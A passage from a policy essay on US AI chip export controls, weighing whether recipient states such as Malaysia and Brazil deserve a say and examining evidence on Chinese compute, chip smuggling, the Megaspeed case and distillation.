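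This is a good defence of the Australia Group, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI chips. The United States imposed its chip rules largely outside the regimes. Members of the Australia Group say they don't discriminate between members and non-members, whereas the chip rules sort buyers by country and by where their owners are headquartered. The chip rules also clearly block sales to peaceful buyers. A Chinese hospital that applied for Blackwell chips would face a presumption of denial even if nobody suspected it of anything. SIPRI suggests that the resolutions' supporters object more to national controls and sanctions than to the regimes, so a defence of the regimes leaves much of their complaint unanswered.

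Western governments also cite studies finding that countries that adopt export controls trade more in high-technology goods. The causation could run the other way, since countries that trade heavily in technology have more reason to adopt controls.

Another reply is that China uses export controls too. On December 2, 2024, the day the Assembly adopted the third resolution, Washington announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have many civilian uses, including in chips and solar cells, and warned companies in other countries not to pass the materials on. Its October 2025 rules on rare earths went further, claiming authority over some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. That resembles the foreign direct product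 rule, which China condemns. China later suspended both measures under its trade truce with the United States.

Chinese officials describe such measures as lawful protection of their own security, or as a response to American ones. The first defence is hard to reconcile with their complaint about American chip controls, which Washington also justifies on security grounds. In 2014 the WTO ruled against Chinese export limits on rare earths after the United States, the European Union and Japan complained. None of this weakens the claim of a country such as Malaysia, which has not restricted supplies to either the United States or China. But it suggests that a right to peaceful uses would also constrain China as a supplier if applied consistently.

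### What the right could require

A right to peaceful uses could mean that suppliers must sell, that they must justify a refusal, or that they must talk to the countries they affect. Some of these duties have much stronger legal and moral support than others.

The treaties provide almost no support for a duty to sell. They commit governments to "facilitate" the "fullest possible" exchange, which leaves a supplier wide room to decide what is possible. Even members of the Australia Group gain no right to each other's goods. A right to chips would also be hard to put into practice, because private companies make them and for several years have had more orders than they could fill. If every country had a right to H200s, someone would have to decide how many each received and which customers would wait.

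A duty to justify refusal has better support. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the covenant and the WTO rules, exchange is the normal case and a restriction needs a reason that the agreement allows. For chips, this duty would require the United States to explain what misuse it fears, why a milder measure wouldn't prevent it, and what the buyer or its government could do to change the decision.

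Some American refusals would pass this test more easily than others. If a Malaysian trading company has no data center and can't say who will use 1,000 H100s, officials have an obvious reason to refuse. Refusing every civilian buyer in China depends on the claim that no one can verify where the chips go. That reason is relevant, but it should weaken if location checks and audits improve. Refusing a sale because it would narrow the American lead in computing power amounts to objecting to the peaceful use itself. Supporters of tight controls who treat the lead as part of security would have to say which dangerous capability the extra chips would bring closer. Otherwise, the same reason would justify refusing any useful technology to any competitor.

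The unexplained choice of Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries also does badly on this test. Even if the evidence is secret, officials could describe the type of problem, such as false addresses or resale through small traders, and say what a country would have to improve to be removed from the list.

This duty is mainly moral and political. Outside trade law, no binding agreement applies it to chips, and the United States has made trade law hard to enforce against it. But American officials accept part of the duty whenever they call the controls non-proliferation, because the word implies that a sale is acceptable once the danger of misuse is contained.

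A duty to consult is the easiest to meet. Parties to the biological and chemical weapons treaties already agree to consult each other when problems arise, and WTO members have a right to request talks. Supporters of tight controls object that advance consultation lets buyers stockpile and may expose intelligence. Both are good reasons to keep a new control secret until it takes effect, but they matter much less afterwards. Washington could then agree with the Malaysian government on what inspections would end the licence requirement, and those talks would not reveal anything to smugglers about the next rule.

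## Proposals to widen the group that sets the controls

Several proposals would give other people or governments a share in writing the controls, whereas a duty to consult would let the Malaysian government discuss a rule that American officials had already written and could keep. The proposals range from requiring BIS to hear from universities and foreign partners before it decides to having a world body set limits that also apply to the United States.

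### Why participation might matter

The most familiar argument is that, in fairness, people who have to obey a rule should have some say in it. The usual reply is that the United States, like a shop, does not govern anyone by declining to sell. This reply works better for exports from California than for the November 2026 rule, because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the new licence requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. If a Malaysian data center wanted to sell 200 used H100s to a university in Kuala Lumpur, it would need permission from the US government. The rule would affect both parties much as a Malaysian law would, although no Malaysian legislator voted on it.

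The fairness argument for giving affected governments a vote is strongest for countries that accept the aim of preventing diversion but object to how Washington pursues it. It does not justify a vote for every affected government, since a government that shelters smugglers is affected too.

Many of these countries have few other forums for raising the subject. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance.

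Participation could also give officials better information. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and its government is well placed to know who owns them and which ones exist only on paper. But on November 18, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was still asking American officials for details of the licence requirements and the limits on serving outside customers. Queiroz (2026) warned in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect the Brazilian federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer. If American officials had talked to the Brazilian government first, they could have considered whether a government research computer needed the same treatment as an order from an unknown trader.

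The last argument concerns enforcement. American officials need Malaysia's help to open crates in Malaysian ports or question company directors there. Malaysia began requiring its own permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips in July 2025, and by November 2026 it was investigating alleged re-exports, but it still ended up on the list. A government has more reason to pay for inspections if it can see how they would improve its standing, and one that helped write the rules would presumably be able to see that.

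### Opening up American rule-making

The smallest change would leave the decision with BIS, with no vote, but would require it to hear from more people before deciding.

The 2018 US export control act already requires a comment period when officials identify "emerging and foundational" technologies. When BIS asked in November 2018 which emerging technologies it should control, with AI among the candidates, it received more than 200 comments. By contrast, the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) lists 13 comments on the December 2024 rule, which BIS had already finished. That rule was more technical, which probably discouraged some people from commenting, but people also have less reason to write after a decision is made.

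BIS has also shown that it can delay a chip rule to collect comments. It published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, invited comments for 120 days and postponed most of the requirements until the comment period closed in May. The Trump administration abandoned the rule just before that deadline. Supporters of tight controls could call this a warning, since the delay gave opponents time to organise and buyers time to stock up. BIS could limit stockpiling by applying the licence requirement at once and delaying only provisions that don't affect it, such as the reporting duties or the method of adding up linked data centers.

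The advisory committees would need different members. Members of the existing committees need a security clearance, so BIS could create another committee that worked only from public information. A university could explain how a threshold would affect a research cluster that several countries share, and a small cloud company could report what the paperwork costs. Chip firms would probably still send the best-prepared people. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes one remedy, used by the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable wood. The council divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies can't win by turning up in larger numbers.

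BIS could give foreign governments confidential notice, with its reasons, before naming their countries. In return, the governments would have to keep the plan secret and respond to the evidence. Washington might reasonably refuse to warn a government whose officials it suspected of tipping off smugglers, but refusing all five governments would be harder to justify.

These proposals would achieve little if BIS could ignore what participants said. Most American agencies must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. Congress could keep most of BIS's exemption from these requirements but make it publish a reply to each serious objection. This would give participants some influence without letting lawsuits delay an urgent control.

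### A group of supplier states

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already share control over exports of chipmaking machines, though no joint body makes the decisions. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, and each then wrote its own rule.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023. Exporters need an individual licence for most destinations, including China, but can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories. The Dutch rule, which followed in September, covers ASML's more advanced immersion machines. These print chip patterns through a thin layer of water and are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML needs a licence to send them anywhere outside the European Union. Neither rule names China as its target.

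A supplier state can take a decision back from Washington by adopting its own control. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government put the same models under its own licensing in September 2024, so ASML applied to The Hague instead. The Dutch gained real power over individual sales, but the American control could have returned if they had approved sales that Washington opposed.

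Allied law also limits what the group could do. The Dutch controls rest on a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted dual-use goods for public security or human rights reasons. Other EU countries may apply the Dutch list to their own exporters but don't have to. Japan's controls rest on a foreign trade law that refers to international peace and security. Neither legal basis fits a control whose only purpose is to keep the United States ahead. A supplier group would therefore push Washington to justify its controls by military use or another danger, which is roughly what critics from recipient states also want.

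Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, and Weinstein want to make this cooperation more permanent. They call for allies to give their officials clear legal power to adopt controls that a few partners have agreed on, without waiting for one of the four existing regimes to act. These partners would form a new regime for the technologies that the existing ones don't handle well. Members would have to adopt matching controls and assign enough staff to licensing and enforcement. They could also promise not to approve a sale that another member had refused. Trager and colleagues describe this "no undercut" practice in the existing regimes.

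In return, a member would help write the common list and could expect Washington to let the member's own officials regulate its companies. The voting rule would be the hardest thing to settle. Under consensus, any member could block a control, as in the existing regimes, though agreement would be easier with only six members and without Russia. Under majority voting, the others could order the Netherlands to stop sales it considered safe. No Dutch government is likely to accept that, because more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China. Consensus on the list, with each government deciding its own licences, is probably the most that members would agree to.

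The MATCH Act, part of the defense bill text that the House was considering in December 2026, would press allies to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with the American ones. Congress wants this because when American toolmakers have to stop selling to a Chinese plant or servicing its machines and a Japanese competitor doesn't, the Americans lose the business and the plant keeps running. Washington could apply pressure by ending the exemptions in the foreign direct product rule and licensing foreign machines itself.

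But an ally that adopts a control to avoid this has had little say in it. The act would make the controls more uniform without widening the group that sets them. It could also weaken the case for joining a regime like the one Wolf and Weinstein want, because a government might doubt its vote would count if Congress could override the result.

### A bargain with recipient states

Supplier groups admit countries based on what they produce, which excludes Malaysia and Brazil. Other proposals would open membership to any country that accepted certain safety rules and would give it access to chips in return.

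Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also use tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The promise to share makes this more generous than the present controls, but members could share the benefits of AI without sharing chips. A member could meet the promise by offering cheap access to an American model, which wouldn't help a researcher in Jakarta train a new one.

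In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to develop safeguards for the largest AI projects and monitor whether countries follow them. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would forbid its members to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not comply. This is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against supplying nuclear material to countries without safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by fixing the problem.

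Members would have to regulate their own developers and track their chips. Belfield would start with a registry of the most advanced chips and their owners. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to begin it. Random audits would follow, and later chips might need built-in security features. The controls would not affect ordinary computing, because the chips covered make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate Belfield cites.

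Belfield expects supplier states to join the agreement partly because they don't want a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. Recipients would join to keep buying chips. Because chips go out of date quickly, a country that stocked up and then left couldn't stay competitive for long.

Suppliers would still make most of the decisions. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome, and the treaty needs only a handful of chip-producing countries to work. Belfield acknowledges that critics could attack it, as they attack the nuclear treaty, for allowing some countries a dangerous technology and denying it to others, but replies that controls already exist and will probably continue, so a rule setting out how excluded countries can regain access is an improvement. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to keep the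 present system, but it doesn't address the concerns of a Malaysian official who wants to help decide what the safeguards are.

Trager and colleagues give recipient states a larger role. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulate civilian AI. Certified countries could refuse to export chips to uncertified ones or to import products from them that depend on AI. An import ban could hurt even a country that makes its own chips. The organisation might also require every certified country to write these restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

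Aviation already combines international standards with national enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether a country meets the international standards. If it doesn't, its airlines can lose access to the American market. The FAA downgraded Malaysia in November 2019, which stopped Malaysian airlines from adding flights to the United States. It restored the country's rating in October 2022, after Malaysia had improved its oversight. Malaysia had no veto over the FAA's decision, but it knew what to fix because the standards were international and public.

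Trager and colleagues suggest that certification might, for example, require countries to license any data center with more than 1,000 AI chips and any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The invented Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s would be right at the first limit. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, its chips would do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the second limit in about a month. The company would need its government's approval before training such a model, and it would have to account for the chips in its data center and report on customers doing similar work.

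Many governments couldn't supervise companies themselves. The organisation could monitor companies on a country's behalf and lend it experts, leaving the government to impose any penalties. Without this help, certification would favour countries that already have engineers to spare.

Trager and colleagues want board seats for countries with and without advanced AI industries, and for technical experts and civil society. They also accept that powerful states may not join unless they have extra influence. One option is to weight votes by the size of each economy, which would give the United States about a quarter of the total, Brazil about 2 percent and Malaysia less than half of 1 percent. Another is to reserve seats for the most advanced countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and change the holders as other countries catch up. A third is to decide by consensus, which formally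 gives every member, including Malaysia, a veto, though powerful states tend to get their way.

Trager and colleagues mention only in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because governments also restrict exports for geopolitical reasons. Singapore's experience suggests that this is a serious problem. Singapore belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes from which Belfield hopes the new agency will grow, yet the United States included it among the five countries in November 2026. Cooperation on testing AI models didn't settle American doubts about where chips were going. A recipient state would have good reason to ask for a firm promise that certification would bring access unless the supplier could show a specific risk of diversion.

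The United States would also have to license its own developers and data centers to the agreed standard, and it would risk losing certification if it didn't. This is the clearest difference from the present rules, which restrict what a foreign company may buy but do little to make an American company with the same chips use them safely. It may also be the main obstacle, since Congress would have to accept outside judgment of American regulation. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and adding members later, but the founders would then write standards that later members would largely have to accept.

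### A global body

Including every country from the start would avoid that problem. China has long argued for giving the UN the central role. In its 2023 plan for AI governance, it also opposed exclusive groups and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt AI supply chains. According to Mills, China used its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 to call for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Judging by these statements, Beijing leans towards an international body that would forbid chip rules rather than write them.

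China has also set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts, which started work in February, and holds a regular global dialogue on AI governance, but none of these bodies can license chip exports.

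A committee vote in November 2026 showed that governments are divided over giving the UN even a modest role. Russia introduced a draft resolution that affirmed the UN's part in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and supported the panel and the dialogue. On November 25 the UN reported that its Second Committee, which handles economic matters, had approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. It names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says the full Assembly would consider the text in December.

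Several opponents objected to the process more than to the idea. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence separate UN talks on digital policy before they had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Cuba, on the supporting side, said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in setting the rules for AI as well as in using it.

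Zambia abstained, saying that no one had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue. A government that can't afford to send someone who understands chips would gain little from a seat there or on a certification board.

The vote makes a UN chip authority seem unlikely, although it was not about export controls, and a country that opposed the draft might still support consultation on chips. The General Assembly gives every member one vote, which would suit recipient states, but it can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind governments, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions. Suppliers would have to agree to any body that could allocate or withhold chips, because the chips and the factories are theirs.

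*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that such a body might enforce. It would prevent anyone, including American companies, from training a model above an agreed amount of compute. Governments would limit and trace chip production, check customers and require hardware that enforced the ceiling. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the ceiling, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The paper says it doesn't assume governments are willing.

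A regime concerned only with the largest training runs would set very different thresholds from those in the American rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often call for extra scrutiny of computing clusters that reach 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 130 times the November rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies. Such a regime could ignore most data centers in Malaysia and Brazil, and much of its work would concern American ones.

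### What would have changed in November 2026

Even without these reforms, Malaysia has been able to bargain. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim raised the matter with President Trump at a summit in Manila. On December 1 he told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). But he refused to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

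The condition concerns factories in Malaysia, while the November licence requirement concerns chips arriving at the country's data centers. Bilateral talks easily mix such subjects, and the deal a country gets may depend more on what it can offer than on the merits of its case. Anwar pointed to the value of American investment, including a $15 billion Google project, and said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

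The proposals would have given Malaysia and Brazil different things to work with.

| Proposal | Before the rule | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More open American rule-making | Confidential notice and a chance to respond | A published answer to their objections |
| Supplier group | No formal role | Appeals to several governments instead of one |
| Certification tied to chip access | A part in writing the standards, if they joined early | Removal of the restriction once they met the standards |
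| Global body | A vote or a seat | A ruling, if the suppliers had agreed to be bound |

More open rule-making would probably have made the most difference to Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that Brazil was most likely listed because of a project under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center. If that is right, Brazil could have offered inspections at Pecém, and BIS could have attached conditions to that site instead of requiring licences for the whole country. As it was, the Brazilian government started assessing the impact after the announcement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

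A supplier group might have left both countries worse off, because every alternative source would have closed at once. Their best hope would have been for another member to object for its own reasons. Taiwan, for instance, might have objected because its companies build servers for Southeast Asian data centers and would lose orders if licences were slow.

Certification would have changed the rule most. Under a system that judged how well Malaysia supervised its data centers, there would have been little reason to exempt American-owned buyers but not their Malaysian competitors, since the same inspectors would have visited both. Malaysia would also have had to do more than it does now, by licensing large data centers and checking their customers, including the Chinese ones that Anwar wants to keep welcoming. It might have failed the first assessment, but its government would then have had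 a list of faults to correct, as it did with its airlines in 2019.

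## Whether the controls slow the countries they target

There would be little point in sharing control of the chip rules if they didn't slow any country down. Judging whether they do means asking whether they reduce the number of chips a country has, whether having fewer chips makes its AI less capable, and whether the result would have been different without the controls. The answers can differ. For example, a country could lose half its chips and keep up by copying other people's models, or fall far behind for lack of money while the controls had no effect. Nearly all the evidence concerns China, the only arms-embargoed country with developers close to the frontier.

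### American and Chinese compute

By most estimates, the United States has between six and nine times as much AI compute as China. Working from customs records, the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent of what became available in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Epoch attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to the export controls.

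Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at about seven times, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine. The estimates differ partly because of what they count. For example, an analyst can reasonably assign a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia to either China or Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms and gets a ratio of about six.

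Chinese developers can lose access to rented chips more easily than to chips they own. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that the United States can monitor what Chinese developers do on rented chips abroad and cut them off almost at once. The November rule on remote access has begun to do this. By early December, data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

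A stockpile of chips doesn't help for long. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a stockpile that made up 3 percent of the total one year would make up less than 1 percent the next if nobody added to it. China therefore has to keep making new chips or obtaining them from abroad.

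### What Huawei can make

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million from Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100 from 2022. With a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

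Huawei's main problem is manufacturing. A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, fit on it. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't pack them as densely as TSMC because export controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made replacements until after 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory add to the difficulty. Even Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 relied partly on a stock of foreign-made silicon, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025).

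Huawei plans to raise performance sevenfold over two generations without much denser transistors. It can build each chip from more or larger pieces of silicon, though this raises costs and causes more defects. It can also design chips for arithmetic with shorter numbers, so that the same silicon does more calculations a second. It hopes to stack layers of circuitry by 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do so two years earlier with better layers. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. One planned system joins 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but chips far apart in such a large system can't exchange data as quickly. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

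Huawei's record is probably the best evidence that export controls reduce China's compute. But most of that evidence concerns controls on chipmaking machines, and the most important of those controls predates the October 2022 rule. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. Everything in Huawei's record is consistent with ITIF's position that Washington should restrict the machines and sell the chips.

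### Restricted chips in China

Some restricted chips reach China anyway, and nobody outside the trade knows how many. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, repeating a figure from November. The estimate excludes chips that Nvidia designed to stay under the American thresholds, such as the H800.

Converting the 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip needs. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, and a Blackwell chip draws about 2. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, which allows only one kilowatt per chip and leaves little for servers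 and cooling. An estimate near one million seems fair if SemiAnalysis's figure covers the power of whole data centers, but the number would be higher if it covers only the chips.

Other estimates cover shorter periods or fewer chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China's customs records for the same two years show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026.

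| Estimate | Period | Coverage | Rough number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanos and colleagues, 1.5 gigawatts | Up to late 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 750,000 to 1.1 million |
| Nanos and colleagues, $11 billion | 2026 | Trade visible in public statistics | Up to 325,000 |
| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024–25 | Advanced AI chips smuggled into China | Over 450,000 |
| Juniewicz, $3 billion | 2024–25 | Malaysia only | About 90,000 |

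The conversions from dollars to chips are based on an assumed price of $34,000 a chip, close to the average for one large buyer in Southeast Asia. Newer chips cost more, so the chip count for 2026 may be too high.

The estimates are closer than they look. Adding the 2026 trade to the 450,000 chips of the two previous years gives up to 775,000, near the bottom of the range of chip counts for 1.5 gigawatts. But this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The customs category includes ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis infers from the high average price that many servers in the category contain AI chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from a model the firm sells to subscribers, so most outsiders can't check it.

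There is also some direct evidence. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a Chinese data center whose equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a 72-chip rack that is among Nvidia's most powerful products. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Neither finding gives a total number of chips. Traces in a model also can't show where the chips were, since a developer could have rented them abroad.

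A million diverted chips would matter a great deal to China. Depending on the mix, they would equal 1.1 to 1.7 million H100s in raw speed, while Huawei's entire output for 2026 equals about 750,000. But they would be roughly a tenth of the compute Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone, so they would affect the balance between the United States and China much less.

Chinese developers also get compute by renting chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". If so, Chinese developers have had nearly twice the compute they would have had if American rules had closed both routes and nothing had replaced the lost compute.

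### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer that senators asked Nvidia about in December 2026, has close ties to China. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. American officials suspected that some of the chips themselves had also gone to China, but Megaspeed denies smuggling.

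In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed. It found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". If the missing 50,000 chips went to China, they outnumbered the licensed H200s, about 40,000 of which Grunewald estimates had entered mainland China since the United States agreed in December 2025 to allow such sales.

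After authorities in Singapore detained Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce then paused its inquiry and delayed for months a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, despite pressure from the Treasury secretary. The Justice Department took over the investigation.

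On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

None of this proves that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but enforcement was weak whether it did or not. Officials relied on a supplier with billions of dollars in sales at stake to count its own customer's chips. A year later, they still hadn't publicly accounted for the 50,000 that the first audit missed. Chinese developers' progress since 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what they could achieve under well-enforced controls.

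### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are only months behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to compare models that anyone can download with closed ones, which companies run on their own servers. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Freedom Frequency puts American laboratories' overall lead at six to nine months.

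Epoch's figure is the most relevant to non-proliferation, because breaking into networks is one of the abilities officials want to keep from spreading. Half a year gives defenders some time to repair software before a model with this ability is free to download, but little time for measures that need new laws or hardware.

These comparisons use publicly available models. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead is probably longer than the comparisons show, unless Chinese companies' unreleased models are just as far ahead of their public ones.

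A lag can have causes other than a shortage of chips. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind in Raschka's comparison, twice as far behind as Kimi. American export controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can use at home, so its model's lag must have other causes, and some of those may also apply to Chinese developers.

Still, there is good reason to think a shortage hurts. Alibaba's top AI scientist blamed a shortage of compute for China's poor chances of taking the lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Speed increases less than compute because researchers must wait for the results of some experiments before designing others.

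If that estimate were right and nothing else mattered, an American laboratory would make almost two years' progress in the time a Chinese one made a year's, and the gap would grow quickly. Instead, the gap remains a matter of months. Either compute matters less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers are getting something from outside that makes up for having less of it.

### Learning from American models

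Developers in the targeted countries have access to the output of American models, which they can use for distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model can pick up methods that the stronger model's developer found through long and expensive experiments. Distillation still takes compute, but much less than discovering the same methods independently.

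On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". The companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

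People disagree about how much of the narrow gap copying explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The official has a motive to stress copying, since the alternative explanations include ineffective chip controls and good Chinese research. The other two may have a motive to play it down.

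Distillation can bring a developer close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake. It also depends on continued access to new American models. If American companies learned to block distillation, the gap could widen even with no change in China's chip supply. Better chip enforcement might have little visible effect on the gap while distillation continued. Parrack warns that the theft of model weights or research secrets could wipe out the American lead overnight, and chip controls wouldn't prevent that either.

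### Why a small gap does not prove failure

A benchmark measures how well a model answers a set of questions, not how many copies of the model a country can run at once. Benchmark results for models such as Kimi therefore don't prove that the controls have failed, although critics sometimes cite these models as proof.

If the United States and China had equally good models that needed the same compute per copy, and the United States had nine times as much compute in total, it could run nine times as many copies. This would make no difference to a single user asking a medical question. But if both governments were searching for weaknesses in each other's networks, the United States could assign several defending copies to every attacking Chinese copy and still have more left over for other work.

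Splitting compute between research and everyday use makes the difference larger. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have about 17 times as much left for running models (8.5 of its nine units, compared with half of China's one unit). This is a simplification, since several American companies would each want to do their own research, but the benchmarks would not show the difference at all.

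Evasion is the other reason for caution. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings, and they don't show which chips trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese laboratories use Blackwell chips and that Nvidia knows it. If the best Chinese models depended on restricted hardware, their quality would be evidence that chips matter and that officials enforced the controls badly. To justify abandoning the controls, a critic has to show that Chinese developers would have done nearly as well without those chips.

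If supporters of the controls attribute every Chinese success to smuggling, renting or copying, no result could count against the policy. They should say in advance how far behind they expect Chinese developers to fall once enforcement improves, and by when.

### Why a large gap would not prove success

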